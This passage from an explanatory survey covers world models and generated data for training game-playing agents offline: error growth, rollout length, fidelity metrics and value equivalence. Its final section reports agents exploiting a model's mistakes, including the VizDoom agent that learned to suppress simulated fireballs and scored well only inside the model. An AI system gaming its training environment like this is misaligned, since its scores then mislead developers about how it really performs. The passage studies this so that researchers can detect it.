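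SynthER helped most when recordings were scarce. In one experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, it came close to the original score using only 3% of the original transitions. Lu and colleagues picked the 3% at random from the whole dataset, which made the task easier because such a sample still contains moments from nearly every kind of situation in the recordings. Taking 3% of the recorded games instead might miss many of these situations, and a developer who has only a few recorded games faces the same problem.

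Generated data also let TD3+BC benefit from larger networks. Making its networks about six times as large barely changed the score with the original recordings (59.5 against 59.0), but with generated data the score rose to 65.9. The other two algorithms did not benefit from larger networks.

For images, Lu and colleagues used an encoder to reduce each frame of 84 by 84 pixels to 50 numbers, and the diffusion model generated transitions in this compressed form. On Visual D4RL, a version of the benchmark in which the agent sees only images, an offline reinforcement-learning method improved by 9.5% on average and behavioural cloning by 6.8%. Most of the 9.5% came from the two datasets of expert play. Behavioural cloning ignores rewards and only copies actions, so its improvement shows that generated data can help an agent without teaching it anything about the consequences of unfamiliar actions.

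These results were all offline. Lu and colleagues also tried SynthER with online data collection, where the diffusion model keeps learning from the agent's new play. For every 10,000 real transitions, it generated a million more, and the agent trained on equal parts real and generated data. The agent could then make 20 updates per real step instead of the usual one, and it matched or beat REDQ, an algorithm designed for such intensive training, on most of six control tasks. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation* (2025) refines this approach for agents that start from recordings and then continue in the real environment. Its method controls whether the diffusion model imitates the recordings or the agent's new play. It models 80% of the generated data on the agent's own recent play, which is closer to what the agent will meet next.

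Copying the recordings more faithfully doesn't help an agent in levels that look different from the recorded ones. Güzel, Bogunovic and Parker-Holder (2025) address this problem in *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*. They first augment the recorded images to make them more varied, and then train a diffusion model to generate further data in a compressed space. The order makes sense because a diffusion model trained on the unaltered recordings would mostly produce more of the same. They tested the method on Visual D4RL and on Procgen, a set of simple games with randomly generated levels, which lets researchers test an agent on levels it has never seen. The method significantly narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar levels without changing the learning algorithm.

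Image augmentation usually involves changes such as shifting or recolouring a frame. This can teach an agent that a red enemy and a blue enemy are equally dangerous, but not what a new kind of enemy does.

Generating single transitions has two drawbacks compared with rollouts. First, the generated data stays close to what the recorded players did, even after the agent has learned to play differently. A rollout uses the agent's current policy, so it shifts the training data towards the situations that this policy produces, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out. Second, errors can still spread during learning, though not during generation. If SynthER produces one false transition from a locked door straight to the treasure, the learning rule will pass the treasure's value to the door, and from there to every state that leads to the door.

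### How small errors become large ones

Suppose that a world model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and that a rollout never recovers from a wrong step. The probability that a rollout of n steps is entirely correct is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 86% for 15 steps, 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000 steps. To get 86% of 1,000-step rollouts entirely right, the model would need an error rate of about one step in 6,600.

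Real rollouts don't follow this formula exactly. Some errors disappear, for example when a misdrawn object scrolls off the screen. More seriously, others make the next error more likely. During training, the model usually predicts each frame from real past frames, but in a rollout it works from its own predictions. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Suppose a model draws the player's sword slightly too faint. No recording contains a faint sword, so the model has never learned how to continue from one. It may draw the sword fainter still, until it disappears a few frames later.

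*Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, measures how a model's prediction errors build up along a sequence. For 512 recorded sequences, it starts the model from the same real states and feeds it the recorded actions, so a change in policy cannot explain any difference between the rollout and the recording. The error in the predicted reward still grew with every step. The model also predicted too many extreme penalties, of the kind given for a collision or for leaving the road. A policy trained on such rollouts might become more cautious than the driving task requires.

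### A bound on the error in the return

The classic result on how a model's errors affect an agent's return is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's return in the real environment and its return in the model, given the model's errors in single steps. Timor and colleagues derived a version for imagination training, in which the reward model also has errors.

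Their version uses *Lipschitz constants*, which measure how sensitive a function is to its input. If two states are a distance δ apart, the policy's actions in them differ by at most L_π · δ. L_f limits how far apart the next states can be, relative to the combined difference in states and actions, and L_r does the same for rewards. The model's error in any single step is at most ε_dyn for the next state and ε_rew for the reward.

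Let a rollout and the real game start from the same state and use the same policy, and let δₜ be the distance between them after t steps. This distance makes the policy choose different actions, and both differences affect the next state. The model then adds a new error of its own. So

δₜ₊₁ ≤ K · δₜ + ε_dyn, where K = L_f(1 + L_π).

How much errors can build up depends on K. Suppose the model misplaces the player by up to 1 pixel per step. If K is 0.9, old errors fade, and the total is at most 7.9 pixels after 15 steps and never exceeds 10. If K is 1, the errors add up to at most 15 pixels after 15 steps. If K is 1.1, the limit is 32 pixels after 15 steps and more than 130,000 after 100, which is too large to be useful because it is wider than any real screen.

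Adding up the resulting errors in the reward, with discounting, gives the bound:

|real return − imagined return| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK)]

The bound holds only if γK is below 1. In the reward term, an error of up to ε_rew on every step adds up over the effective horizon. The dynamics term has the extra factor 1/(1 − γK) because a wrong state also affects all later ones. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.5, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10. It multiplies the dynamics error by about 42 if L_f is 0.5, and by about 245 if L_f is 0.7. If L_f is 0.75, γK is no longer below 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

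Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 test configurations with known constants, of which 150 were synthetic and 375 came from a standard family of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The bound held in every configuration, but it was usually much larger than the real gap, by a median factor of about 29 on the control problems and about 286 on the synthetic ones. In the worst cases on both benchmarks, the real gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so there is little room for a tighter formula based on the same constants.

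For video games, the condition is a bigger obstacle than the bound's looseness. With Dreamer 3's discount factor of 0.997, K would have to be below about 1.003. But in games, tiny differences often have large consequences. A player standing one pixel further left may fall off a ledge. A policy that switches from "jump" to "run" at some distance from an enemy is just as abrupt. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails, and their analysis also assumes an environment without randomness. The errors in the formula are also worst cases over *all* states and actions, and a fixed dataset gives no way to measure them for those it doesn't cover. So the bound helps explain why errors grow, but nobody could use it to certify an agent for a typical game.

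A separate experiment in the same paper bears on where more recordings would help. Timor and colleagues built an artificial environment out of random neural networks and trained models on increasing amounts of data from it. With ten times as much data, the reward error fell by a factor of about 9, while the error in the next state fell by only about 22%. At that rate, halving the state error would take over 500 times as much data. The exact figures depend on the environment and the networks, but a reward is a single number and a state is many, so it is plausible that states are the harder part in games too. (Very rare rewards, as in the previous section, could reverse this.)

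Random errors in the reward are provably much less harmful than systematic ones. If the reward model's errors average zero, they cancel out over many rollouts. But if the model consistently overestimates the reward for standing in a certain corner, generating more rollouts only gives the agent a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### How long a rollout should be

If errors grow with rollout length, the shortest rollout would seem safest. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) studied the trade-off in rollout length using model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that collects data online.

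"When to Trust Your Model" first considers full-length rollouts and bounds how much the model could overstate a policy's return. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. If the model's probabilities are off by 1% and the policy has not changed since it collected the data, the bound is 198, which is too large to guarantee anything.

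Janner and colleagues' remedy was the *branched rollout*, which starts from a random state in the real data and follows the current policy in the model for k steps. With k = 1, this is essentially Sutton's Dyna. Rollouts can be shorter than the task, because an agent can practise the end of a long game by starting from a recorded state near the end. Janner and colleagues note that many earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task and had to be tested on shortened versions of the benchmarks.

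Starting from real data has a cost, because those states come from an *older* policy. Let ε_π measure how much the policy has changed since then and ε_m the model's error under the current policy. In the more realistic of their bounds, which simplifies to the form below, the model can overstate the return by at most

2r_max · [γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k · ε_m / (1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward. As k grows, the part with ε_π shrinks, because more of the experience comes from the current policy. The part with ε_m grows, because there is more time for the model to go wrong. It follows that making a rollout longer pays off as long as γᵏ⁻¹ is greater than ε_m/ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is half the size of the policy change, 11 steps if it is 90%, and 0 if the two are equal, in which case the model is of no use.

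This version of the bound depends on an empirical finding. Janner and colleagues' original version assumed the worst case for the model's error under a changed policy, so its best rollout length was always 0. They then measured this error and found that it rose more slowly as the policy changed if the model had been trained on more data. A well-trained model therefore works somewhat beyond its training data, which justifies using it.

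Short rollouts worked best in practice. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 step to 15 during training. A fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. When Janner and colleagues replayed one sequence of 450 real actions through the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread further apart until the regular hopping motion was hard to recognise.

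An agent can get as much practice from short rollouts as from long ones, because the program can start a great many of them. MBPO made between 20 and 40 policy updates for every real step. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it had learned as much after 300,000 real steps as the model-free algorithm it builds on had after 3 million. On Hopper, a policy's return in the model closely tracked its return in the real simulator, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

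Branching rollouts from recorded states, as Dreamer also does, works just as well with fixed recordings. But in MBPO, the agent regularly adds its latest play to the data, which keeps ε_π small and helps correct the model in the places the agent has started to visit. Offline, the policy moves further from the recordings with every update, and no new play is added to close the gap, so both terms of the bound get worse. A larger ε_π favours longer rollouts and a larger ε_m favours shorter ones, so the bound doesn't determine which length is best. Many offline methods keep rollouts short and subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain.

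*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead makes long rollouts more stable. Its model predicts the change from one state to the next, and a normalising layer keeps the overall size of the network's internal values fixed. This limits the predicted change in each step, so the predicted states can't grow exponentially over a rollout. The method also trains 100 models, where MBPO-style methods typically train about five, because over long rollouts the errors of a small group add up too quickly for disagreement among its models to measure uncertainty well.

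### Training the model on imperfect input

Exposure bias comes from training on perfect input, so one remedy is to make the input imperfect. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) lists several ways to do this in video models. *Diffusion forcing* adds a different amount of noise to each frame in a training sequence, so the model learns to continue from partly corrupted frames. *Self-forcing* has the model generate a stretch of frames during training and uses those frames as its input.

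The training noise stands in for the model's own mistakes. If the model has often seen a sword blurred by noise and had to predict a sharp one, a slightly faint sword in a rollout should no longer disrupt its predictions. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to past frames when it generates rollouts, so that small imperfections in those frames matter less (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

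Training on the model's own output is closer to what happens in a rollout. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the interactive video model Matrix-Game 2.0 is trained with some real past frames randomly replaced by generated ones, and it must still produce a reasonable next frame. This works for small deviations, but the correct next frame is less clear after a large one. If an enemy went left in the recording and right in the generated frames, both continuations may be valid, but training the model to return to the recorded frame would teach it that enemies jump across the screen.

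None of these methods eliminates the problem, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also concludes. A theorem in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) suggests one reason. It divides a model's error into error in situations like the recorded ones and error in all others. Training on rollouts reduces only the first part, so the average prediction error falls but a planner that uses the model succeeds no more often. The proof assumes that neither kind of training includes the unfamiliar states and that these states determine whether the planner succeeds. Both assumptions fit the example of the treasure room that no recorded player entered, though they may be too strict for some games.

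## How the fidelity of generated states is tested

A world model's average prediction error can fall without the model becoming more useful, so researchers also test generated states in other ways. The least demanding tests compare images, while the most demanding one trains an agent on the generated states and then has it play the real game. Tests between these two check whether the model tracks game variables, responds to button presses and follows the rules, and whether policies rank in the same order in the model as in the real game.

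### Picture scores

The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) compares a generated frame with the real one, pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two frames' pixel values, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can have. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better.

Suppose a game like Pong has a two-pixel white ball on a black screen of 64 by 64 pixels. If the model leaves out the ball, two of the 4,096 pixels are completely wrong and the rest are correct. With MAX = 1, the MSE is 2/4,096 and the PSNR is about 33 dB. If the model instead draws everything correctly but makes every pixel brighter by 5% of the full range, the MSE is 0.05² and the PSNR is 26 dB. The frame without the ball gets the better score, though no agent could learn to play from such frames.

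The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results. In the Pong example, it favours the frame without a ball over the brightened frame even more strongly than PSNR does. *PlayGen2* (2026) uses windows of 11 by 11 pixels to evaluate models of a shooter. At that size, the Pong frame has 2,916 windows, and a ball in the middle lies in only 132 of them. Even if all 132 score 0, the frame without a ball averages 0.95 out of 1. The brightened frame averages less than 0.1 with the index's usual settings, because SSIM compares brightness in relative terms and 5% is a large change from black.

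LPIPS (*learned perceptual image patch similarity*) runs both frames through an image-recognition network and measures how much the network's internal features differ. According to *LoopNav* (2025), it agrees with human judgement better than pixel comparisons do, but *WorldGym* (2025) found hardly any difference on 128 generated robot videos. The correlation with people's judgement of whether a video looked like the original was 0.42 for LPIPS, 0.40 for squared error and 0.39 for SSIM.

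These scores all need a matching real frame, which is a problem in long rollouts. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) presented GameNGen, a diffusion model that generates the shooter Doom at 20 frames per second while somebody plays it. When it predicted a single frame from real past frames, its PSNR was 29.4 dB, similar to a heavily compressed JPEG. In a 320 by 240 frame, that equals the error from 88 completely wrong pixels, enough to hide a distant monster. When it continued from its own frames, PSNR fell steadily, mainly because the player moved at a slightly different speed than in the recording, so the generated and recorded frames soon showed different places. A generated frame from a few steps further down the corridor gets a poor score, but an agent can learn from it just as well.

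*Fréchet distances* avoid the matching problem by comparing whole collections. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this for images and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) for clips. A network turns each image or clip into a list of features. The score then compares the features' means μ and covariances Σ in the real (r) and generated (g) collections, as *WoVR* (2026) sets out for FVD:

distance = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

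Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The distance is 0 if both collections have the same means and covariances, and lower is better.

The FVD formula doesn't include button presses. If 1,000 real clips were each paired with the button presses from another clip, the FVD would still be exactly 0, but a model that mismatched clips and button presses like this would be useless for training. Rare events also have little effect on the score. If one real clip in 1,000 shows the treasure room, a model that never generates that room gets almost the same score as one that does. For some kinds of video, these distances are also unreliable measures of how good the videos look to people. *MAD* (2026) reports that FID and FVD do not strictly follow human preference for driving videos.

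### Whether people can tell the difference

Valevski and colleagues presented GameNGen as the first game engine made entirely of a neural network that people could play in real time, at high quality and over long sessions. To test its fidelity, they showed ten people pairs of short clips, one from Doom and one from GameNGen, and asked which was the real game. The raters were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With clips taken after GameNGen had run for 5 to 10 minutes, they were right 50% of the time. This last result rests on 150 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by about 8 percentage points either way, and it doesn't show that the picture got better over time.

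People who know a model's weaknesses do better. Valevski and colleagues could themselves often identify the real game after a few seconds of play.

GameNGen's raters only watched clips, so they couldn't press a button to see whether a door would open. The clips were also too short to test the model's memory. Its input covers the last 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and no clip was longer than that, so the raters could not have noticed if a monster killed a minute earlier had come back to life. Having people play inside the model, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did with Dreamer 4, is a much harder test.

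### Game variables and button presses

If researchers can read a game's variables, they can check the model's predictions directly. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the fighting game Street Fighter 3. While programs played the game, the researchers recorded the timer and both fighters' health and skill meters from the emulator's memory. They trained a model, also called StatePlay, on 10,000 five-second clips to predict these variables together with the frames. On 100 test clips, its predictions of the variables were off by about 5% of each variable's range on average. The tests of StarWM do something similar for units and the map in StarCraft II.

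A 5% error hardly matters when a fighter is at half health, but it can change what happens next when a value is near either end of its scale. The fight ends when a fighter's health reaches zero, and a special attack called a super art requires a full skill meter. The test was also fairly easy, since the model received the correct values for the first frame and only had to track them for a few seconds.

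Lin and colleagues compared StatePlay with three other video models that they trained further on the same clips. A tracking program checked whether the fighter moved in the commanded direction, and an image classifier checked whether it made the commanded attack. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that accepts video, to judge whether each clip followed the rules, for example whether the right fighter won.

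| Model | SSIM (higher is better) | Correct movements | Correct attacks | Follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.240 | 40% | 7% | 49% |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.352 | 40% | 12% | 42% |
| ReactiveGWM | 0.376 | 95% | 100% | 64% |
| StatePlay | 0.378 | 93% | 95% | 82% |

HY-World's SSIM was close to ReactiveGWM's, but it produced the right attack only 12% of the time, which is no better than picking one of the six attacks at random. An agent trained in it would learn that its choice of attack button makes little difference. ReactiveGWM responded to buttons at least as well as StatePlay and had almost the same SSIM, but it broke the rules much more often. In one clip, a fighter with no health left kept attacking, and in another, the player lost all health and then celebrated a win. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the gap between the two models was about the same, 78% to 60%.

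*Programmable World Model* (2026) points out that StatePlay predicts its variables, so errors in them can build up over a long rollout and lead to wrong frames.

The best way to test a model's response to actions is to load the same saved game several times, press a different button each time and compare the results with the model's predictions. Recordings of play contain only one action for each moment, so a developer who has nothing else can check the model's response only to the actions players took.

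The reverse test keeps the frame and the action the same and changes something the player cannot see. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes such a test with 50 pairs of situations in which a different hidden state should lead to a different ending. The best of 11 video models produced both correct endings in 32% of the pairs when its prompt contained only the rules. If each situation had two possible endings, a model that picked at random would get both right in 25% of the pairs, so 32% is weak evidence that even the best model used the hidden state.

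### Obedience to the rules

A model can obey the rules at almost every step and still have learned very little about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 on a board 1,000 rows high. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if the column is already full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

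Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. In a game without chance, two sequences of moves that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. In an open part of Sutton's maze, for example, going right and then down leads to the same square as going down and then right, so a model should allow the same moves after both. The *compression* test measures how often it does. The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations must be legal after one sequence but not the other, and measures how many of these the model gets right.

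The tests were applied to two transformers that other researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. One was trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games of random legal moves. Both made legal moves when they played without intervention. However, the championship model scored 0.00 out of 1 for compression and recognised only 27% of the continuations that distinguish one position from another. The random-game model scored 0.98 for compression and recognised 100% of these continuations.

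Vafa and colleagues then occasionally replaced a model's move with another legal one. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, only 66% of the championship model's games stayed legal to the end, and with a 10% chance only 5% did. For the random-game model, the share of games that stayed legal never fell below 96%.

This matters a great deal for offline training because of distribution shift. Expert recordings may therefore be good for imitation but poor for learning the rules.

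A similar experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. A transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes passed the compression test for 10% of states. A much larger one, trained on 31 million routes that were nearly the shortest, passed for 5%, and a third, trained on 91 million random routes, passed for 50%. All three models predicted a legal next turn almost every time.

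Other results on Othello seem more encouraging. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because a network can encode the position and still fail to use it consistently. In the taxi experiment, Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from the models' internal values more than 90% of the time, even in the models that failed the compression test most often.

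These tests need a game with known rules, a finite number of states and no chance events. Extending them to a video game with random enemies would require comparing the probabilities of continuations, which is much harder.

### Why better predictions may not help

Developers usually train a world model to give the recorded next states a high probability, but they want a policy with a high return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the gap between these goals *objective mismatch*. The training loss penalizes an error equally whether or not it affects a decision.

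Lambert and colleagues tested 1,000 models of Cartpole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 models of a running robot called Half Cheetah. A model's accuracy on data from across the whole range of states showed no clear relation to the reward of an agent that planned with that model.

In another experiment, they changed the last layer of a good Cartpole model, which contains about 1% of the network's parameters, to make the model worse for planning without making its predictions less accurate. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score for predicting the next state improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often such models come up in ordinary training, but model exploitation may uncover similar errors.

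As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but it required knowing a good path in advance.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable when the agent has a single task, because the model only has to be accurate for what the agent currently does. That argument relies on fresh data from the current policy, which an offline agent doesn't have.

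### Getting the values right

If many prediction errors don't matter, perhaps a model only needs to get the right values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, one step of learning computes

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

where E is the average over the policy's actions and the next states s′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

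For example, suppose two squares in the maze are both five moves from the goal, and the model generates one in place of the other. Both squares have the same value under a policy that always takes the shortest route, so the mistake doesn't affect learning. But if another policy often gets stuck near one of them, their values differ and the update is wrong.

The more policies and functions a model must give correct value updates for, the fewer ways it can differ from the true model. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model gives correct updates for all policies and functions. In a maze with 54 open squares and four actions, four suitable policies and 54 suitable functions are enough to determine every transition. Both the policy and the critic change throughout imagination training, so a model that was good enough at the start may not be good enough later.

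Grimm and colleagues also prove that training for accurate predictions can fail to find a value-equivalent model when the network is too small to represent the game exactly. The most accurate network of that size may use its capacity to model scenery, even though another network of the same size would get every value right.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea further and applies it to MuZero, the planning program whose model predicts rewards, values and moves but not the screen. He, Moerland and colleagues tested the accuracy of such models in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for various policies over a limited number of steps with the real total. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies,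 and its errors grew as the policies differed more from the ones that had collected the data.

MuZero can still play well because its search favours moves that are already likely under its learned policy, and the model is more accurate for those moves. The result is less encouraging for offline training, because leaving out irrelevant detail makes a model easier to learn but doesn't make it accurate for unfamiliar policies.

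### Agreement on which policies are better

A more practical test runs several trained policies in both the model and the real environment and compares their scores. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with four robot policies, using Gemini 2.0 to judge from the generated videos whether the robot had completed its task. Across three tasks, the resulting success rates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, compared with 0.41 for a conventional simulator. With only four policies per task, a high correlation can easily occur by chance, so the result is less certain than it looks.

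The correlation depended heavily on how the model receives actions. It was 0.94 with the method Li and colleagues developed, but −0.33 and −0.86 with two alternatives, which means that those versions tended to give worse policies higher scores. The FID scores for the three versions were 61, 76 and 72. The best version therefore had the lowest FID, but the scores did not show that the other two would mislead a developer.

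None of the four policies had trained inside the model, so the test could not detect model exploitation. A stricter test would include policies trained inside the model.

### Which scores predict usefulness

The largest study of this question concerns robots. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 324,000 short generated segments from models that more than 100 teams had submitted to a competition, and chained them into long episodes. People graded each episode from 0 to 3, with a grade of 2 or 3 meaning that the robot succeeded or failed as it had in reality, and a grade of 0 or 1 meaning that it did not. The researchers then calculated how well automatic scores predicted these grades.

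Measures of visual fidelity had the highest average correlation, 0.78, followed by measures of geometry with 0.71. The highest correlation for a single measure was 0.88, for whether objects keep their appearance from frame to frame. But two measures of picture stability had negative correlations, −0.45 for the background and −0.42 for textures. A model can score very well on stability by generating a still image and ignoring the robot's actions.

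The 0.78 figure probably overstates how much visual quality helps. Grades 2 and 3 differ mostly in visual quality, as do grades 0 and 1, so the grades partly measure the same thing as the scores. Ma and colleagues conclude that following actions faithfully over long rollouts matters more than short-term realism. Several general video models in their tests looked convincing at first but drifted within 40 seconds.

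Li and colleagues also found mixed results for FID, which they used to compare policies rather than world models. It correlated well with real success in simple tasks with one or two objects, but much less in the harder task of clearing a table.

These results may be consistent with the weak correlations from *WorldGym* and the rule-breaking in *StatePlay*. When some models in a comparison are so bad that objects melt, a picture score will separate them from the rest. Once all the models look good, the remaining errors may be ones that such scores can't measure, like the empty health bar in Street Fighter.

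No comparable study seems to exist for games. Such a study would take many world models of the same game, score each in several ways, train an agent in each, and check which scores predict the agents' returns in the real game. The existing evidence is piecemeal. In the Atari experiments by Buesing and colleagues, the models that fitted recordings better were worse for agents that consulted them before each move. This is a reason not to assume the robot results carry over to games, particularly because a game may depend on a two-pixel ball, whereas a robot's task often depends on large, visible objects.

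### Training an agent and testing it in the real game

Researchers can test fidelity directly by training an agent on generated states and measuring its return in the real game. However, a poor return could come from a bad model, an unsuitable learning algorithm or an unlucky run, and a good return also has several possible explanations.

*Pre-Training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recordings to choose actions that fit a desired return. Before using the recordings, it trained the network on sequences from a random *Markov chain* with 100 states, each with its own randomly chosen probabilities for what would come next. The states were symbols with no connection to the task.

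The tasks involved controlling simulated walking robots, with 12 sets of recordings and 20 runs for each. The average score was 67.7 without pre-training, 73.6 with it, and 69.9 when the pre-training used Wikipedia text instead. Even pre-training on independently drawn symbols, which contain no pattern to predict, gave a better result than none. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method with a different kind of network, also improved after pre-training on random data.

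If random symbols can raise an agent's score by almost 6 points, a similar gain from generated game states doesn't prove that the states resemble the game. The extra training may simply give the network a better starting point.

This objection is strongest when the agent also learns from real recordings. It is much weaker when the policy learns only from generated data, as in the SynthER experiments on robots and mazes, because a random chain contains no information about which actions earn rewards. In imagination training with Dreamer 3, the policy's inputs, h and z, come from a network trained on real recordings, so an advantage over ordinary behavioural cloning might be due to better inputs and not to the rollouts.

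Researchers can separate these explanations with controls. One control trains a clone on the same inputs, h and z. Another gives the agent the same amount of generated data with the next states shuffled, which keeps the individual frames but breaks the link between actions and results. If the agent improves as much with shuffled data as with unshuffled data, it didn't need accurate predictions.

The choice of which policy to report also matters, because an agent's score usually rises and falls during training. Some papers report the best score the agent reached. The Markov-chain paper notes that finding this score requires playing the real environment, which an offline agent isn't supposed to do, so it gives the average over the last four evaluations as its main result. A developer without access to the game until the end would have to pick a policy without knowing any of these scores.

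## How agents exploit a model's mistakes

A policy trained inside a world model can score highly because it plays well or because the model's errors inflate its score, and training rewards both equally. The more strongly training optimizes for a high score, the more likely it is that these errors have inflated the top policy's score.

### Why optimisation finds errors

Suppose ten policies would each earn a return of 50 in the real game, and the model's score for each one is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. A developer who picks a policy at random will see a score of 50 on average, but one who picks the policy with the highest score will see about 65 on average, even though that policy would still earn only 50 in the real game. The highest score averages about 75 with 100 policies to choose from, and about 82 with 1,000.

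So far, the developer's only problem is an unrealistic expectation. When the policies differ in what they would really earn, the developer can also choose a worse one. If one of the ten would really earn 60, the model ranks it first only about a third of the time.

The problem gets worse when the model is more accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose ten policies resemble the recorded players and earn 50 in the game, and the model's scores for them have a standard deviation of 2. Ten others play in unfamiliar ways and earn 40, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15. The best score averages 53 among the familiar policies and 63 among the unfamiliar ones. Nearly nine times out of ten, a developer who picks the highest score ends up with an unfamiliar policy that is 10 points worse. This happens even though the model isn't biased towards unfamiliar play, because its larger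 errors there make an unfamiliar policy more likely to get the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes one policy in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score in the model, rather than choosing from a list. Neighbouring policies share most of their errors, so the figures above don't carry over directly. But a search that always moves towards a higher score can reach errors that a random sample of policies would almost never hit.

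### The VizDoom experiment

The classic case in a game comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They used Take Cover, a task in VizDoom, a version of the shooter Doom made for AI research. Monsters across the room throw fireballs, and the player can only step left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750 over 100 games.

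Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. One network compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and a recurrent network then learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy they trained had only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm improved it entirely in the model, never in the real game, by testing 64 variants at a time and favouring those that survived longest.

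In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in Doom. The policy also received the recurrent network's entire internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for the agent to find movements that steered the model.

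To remedy this, they made the model more random. The recurrent network samples from several alternatives, such as a monster firing or waiting. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, changes the odds. Each alternative's weight is proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is its original probability. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at τ = 1, the chance falls to 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and to about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16%. The temperature also adjusts the amount of noise within each alternative.

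Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between games.

| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
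| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent earned an almost perfect score without learning to dodge, then did slightly worse than random play in the real game. This differs a little from the fireball trick, since the agent didn't have to find a way to prevent the fireballs.

At τ = 1, fireballs were common enough for the agent to learn dodging, but it still survived longer in the model than in the game. Raising τ slightly, which adds randomness, made it survive longer in the game than in the model. A trick for putting out fireballs depends on the model reacting to the agent's movements in a particular way, and noise makes that reaction unreliable, while stepping out of a fireball's path works with or without noise. With too much randomness, the agent dies by bad luck and learns nothing from it. At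 τ = 1.3 its score in the real game fell back to 753, but it was more cautious and its results varied much less from game to game.

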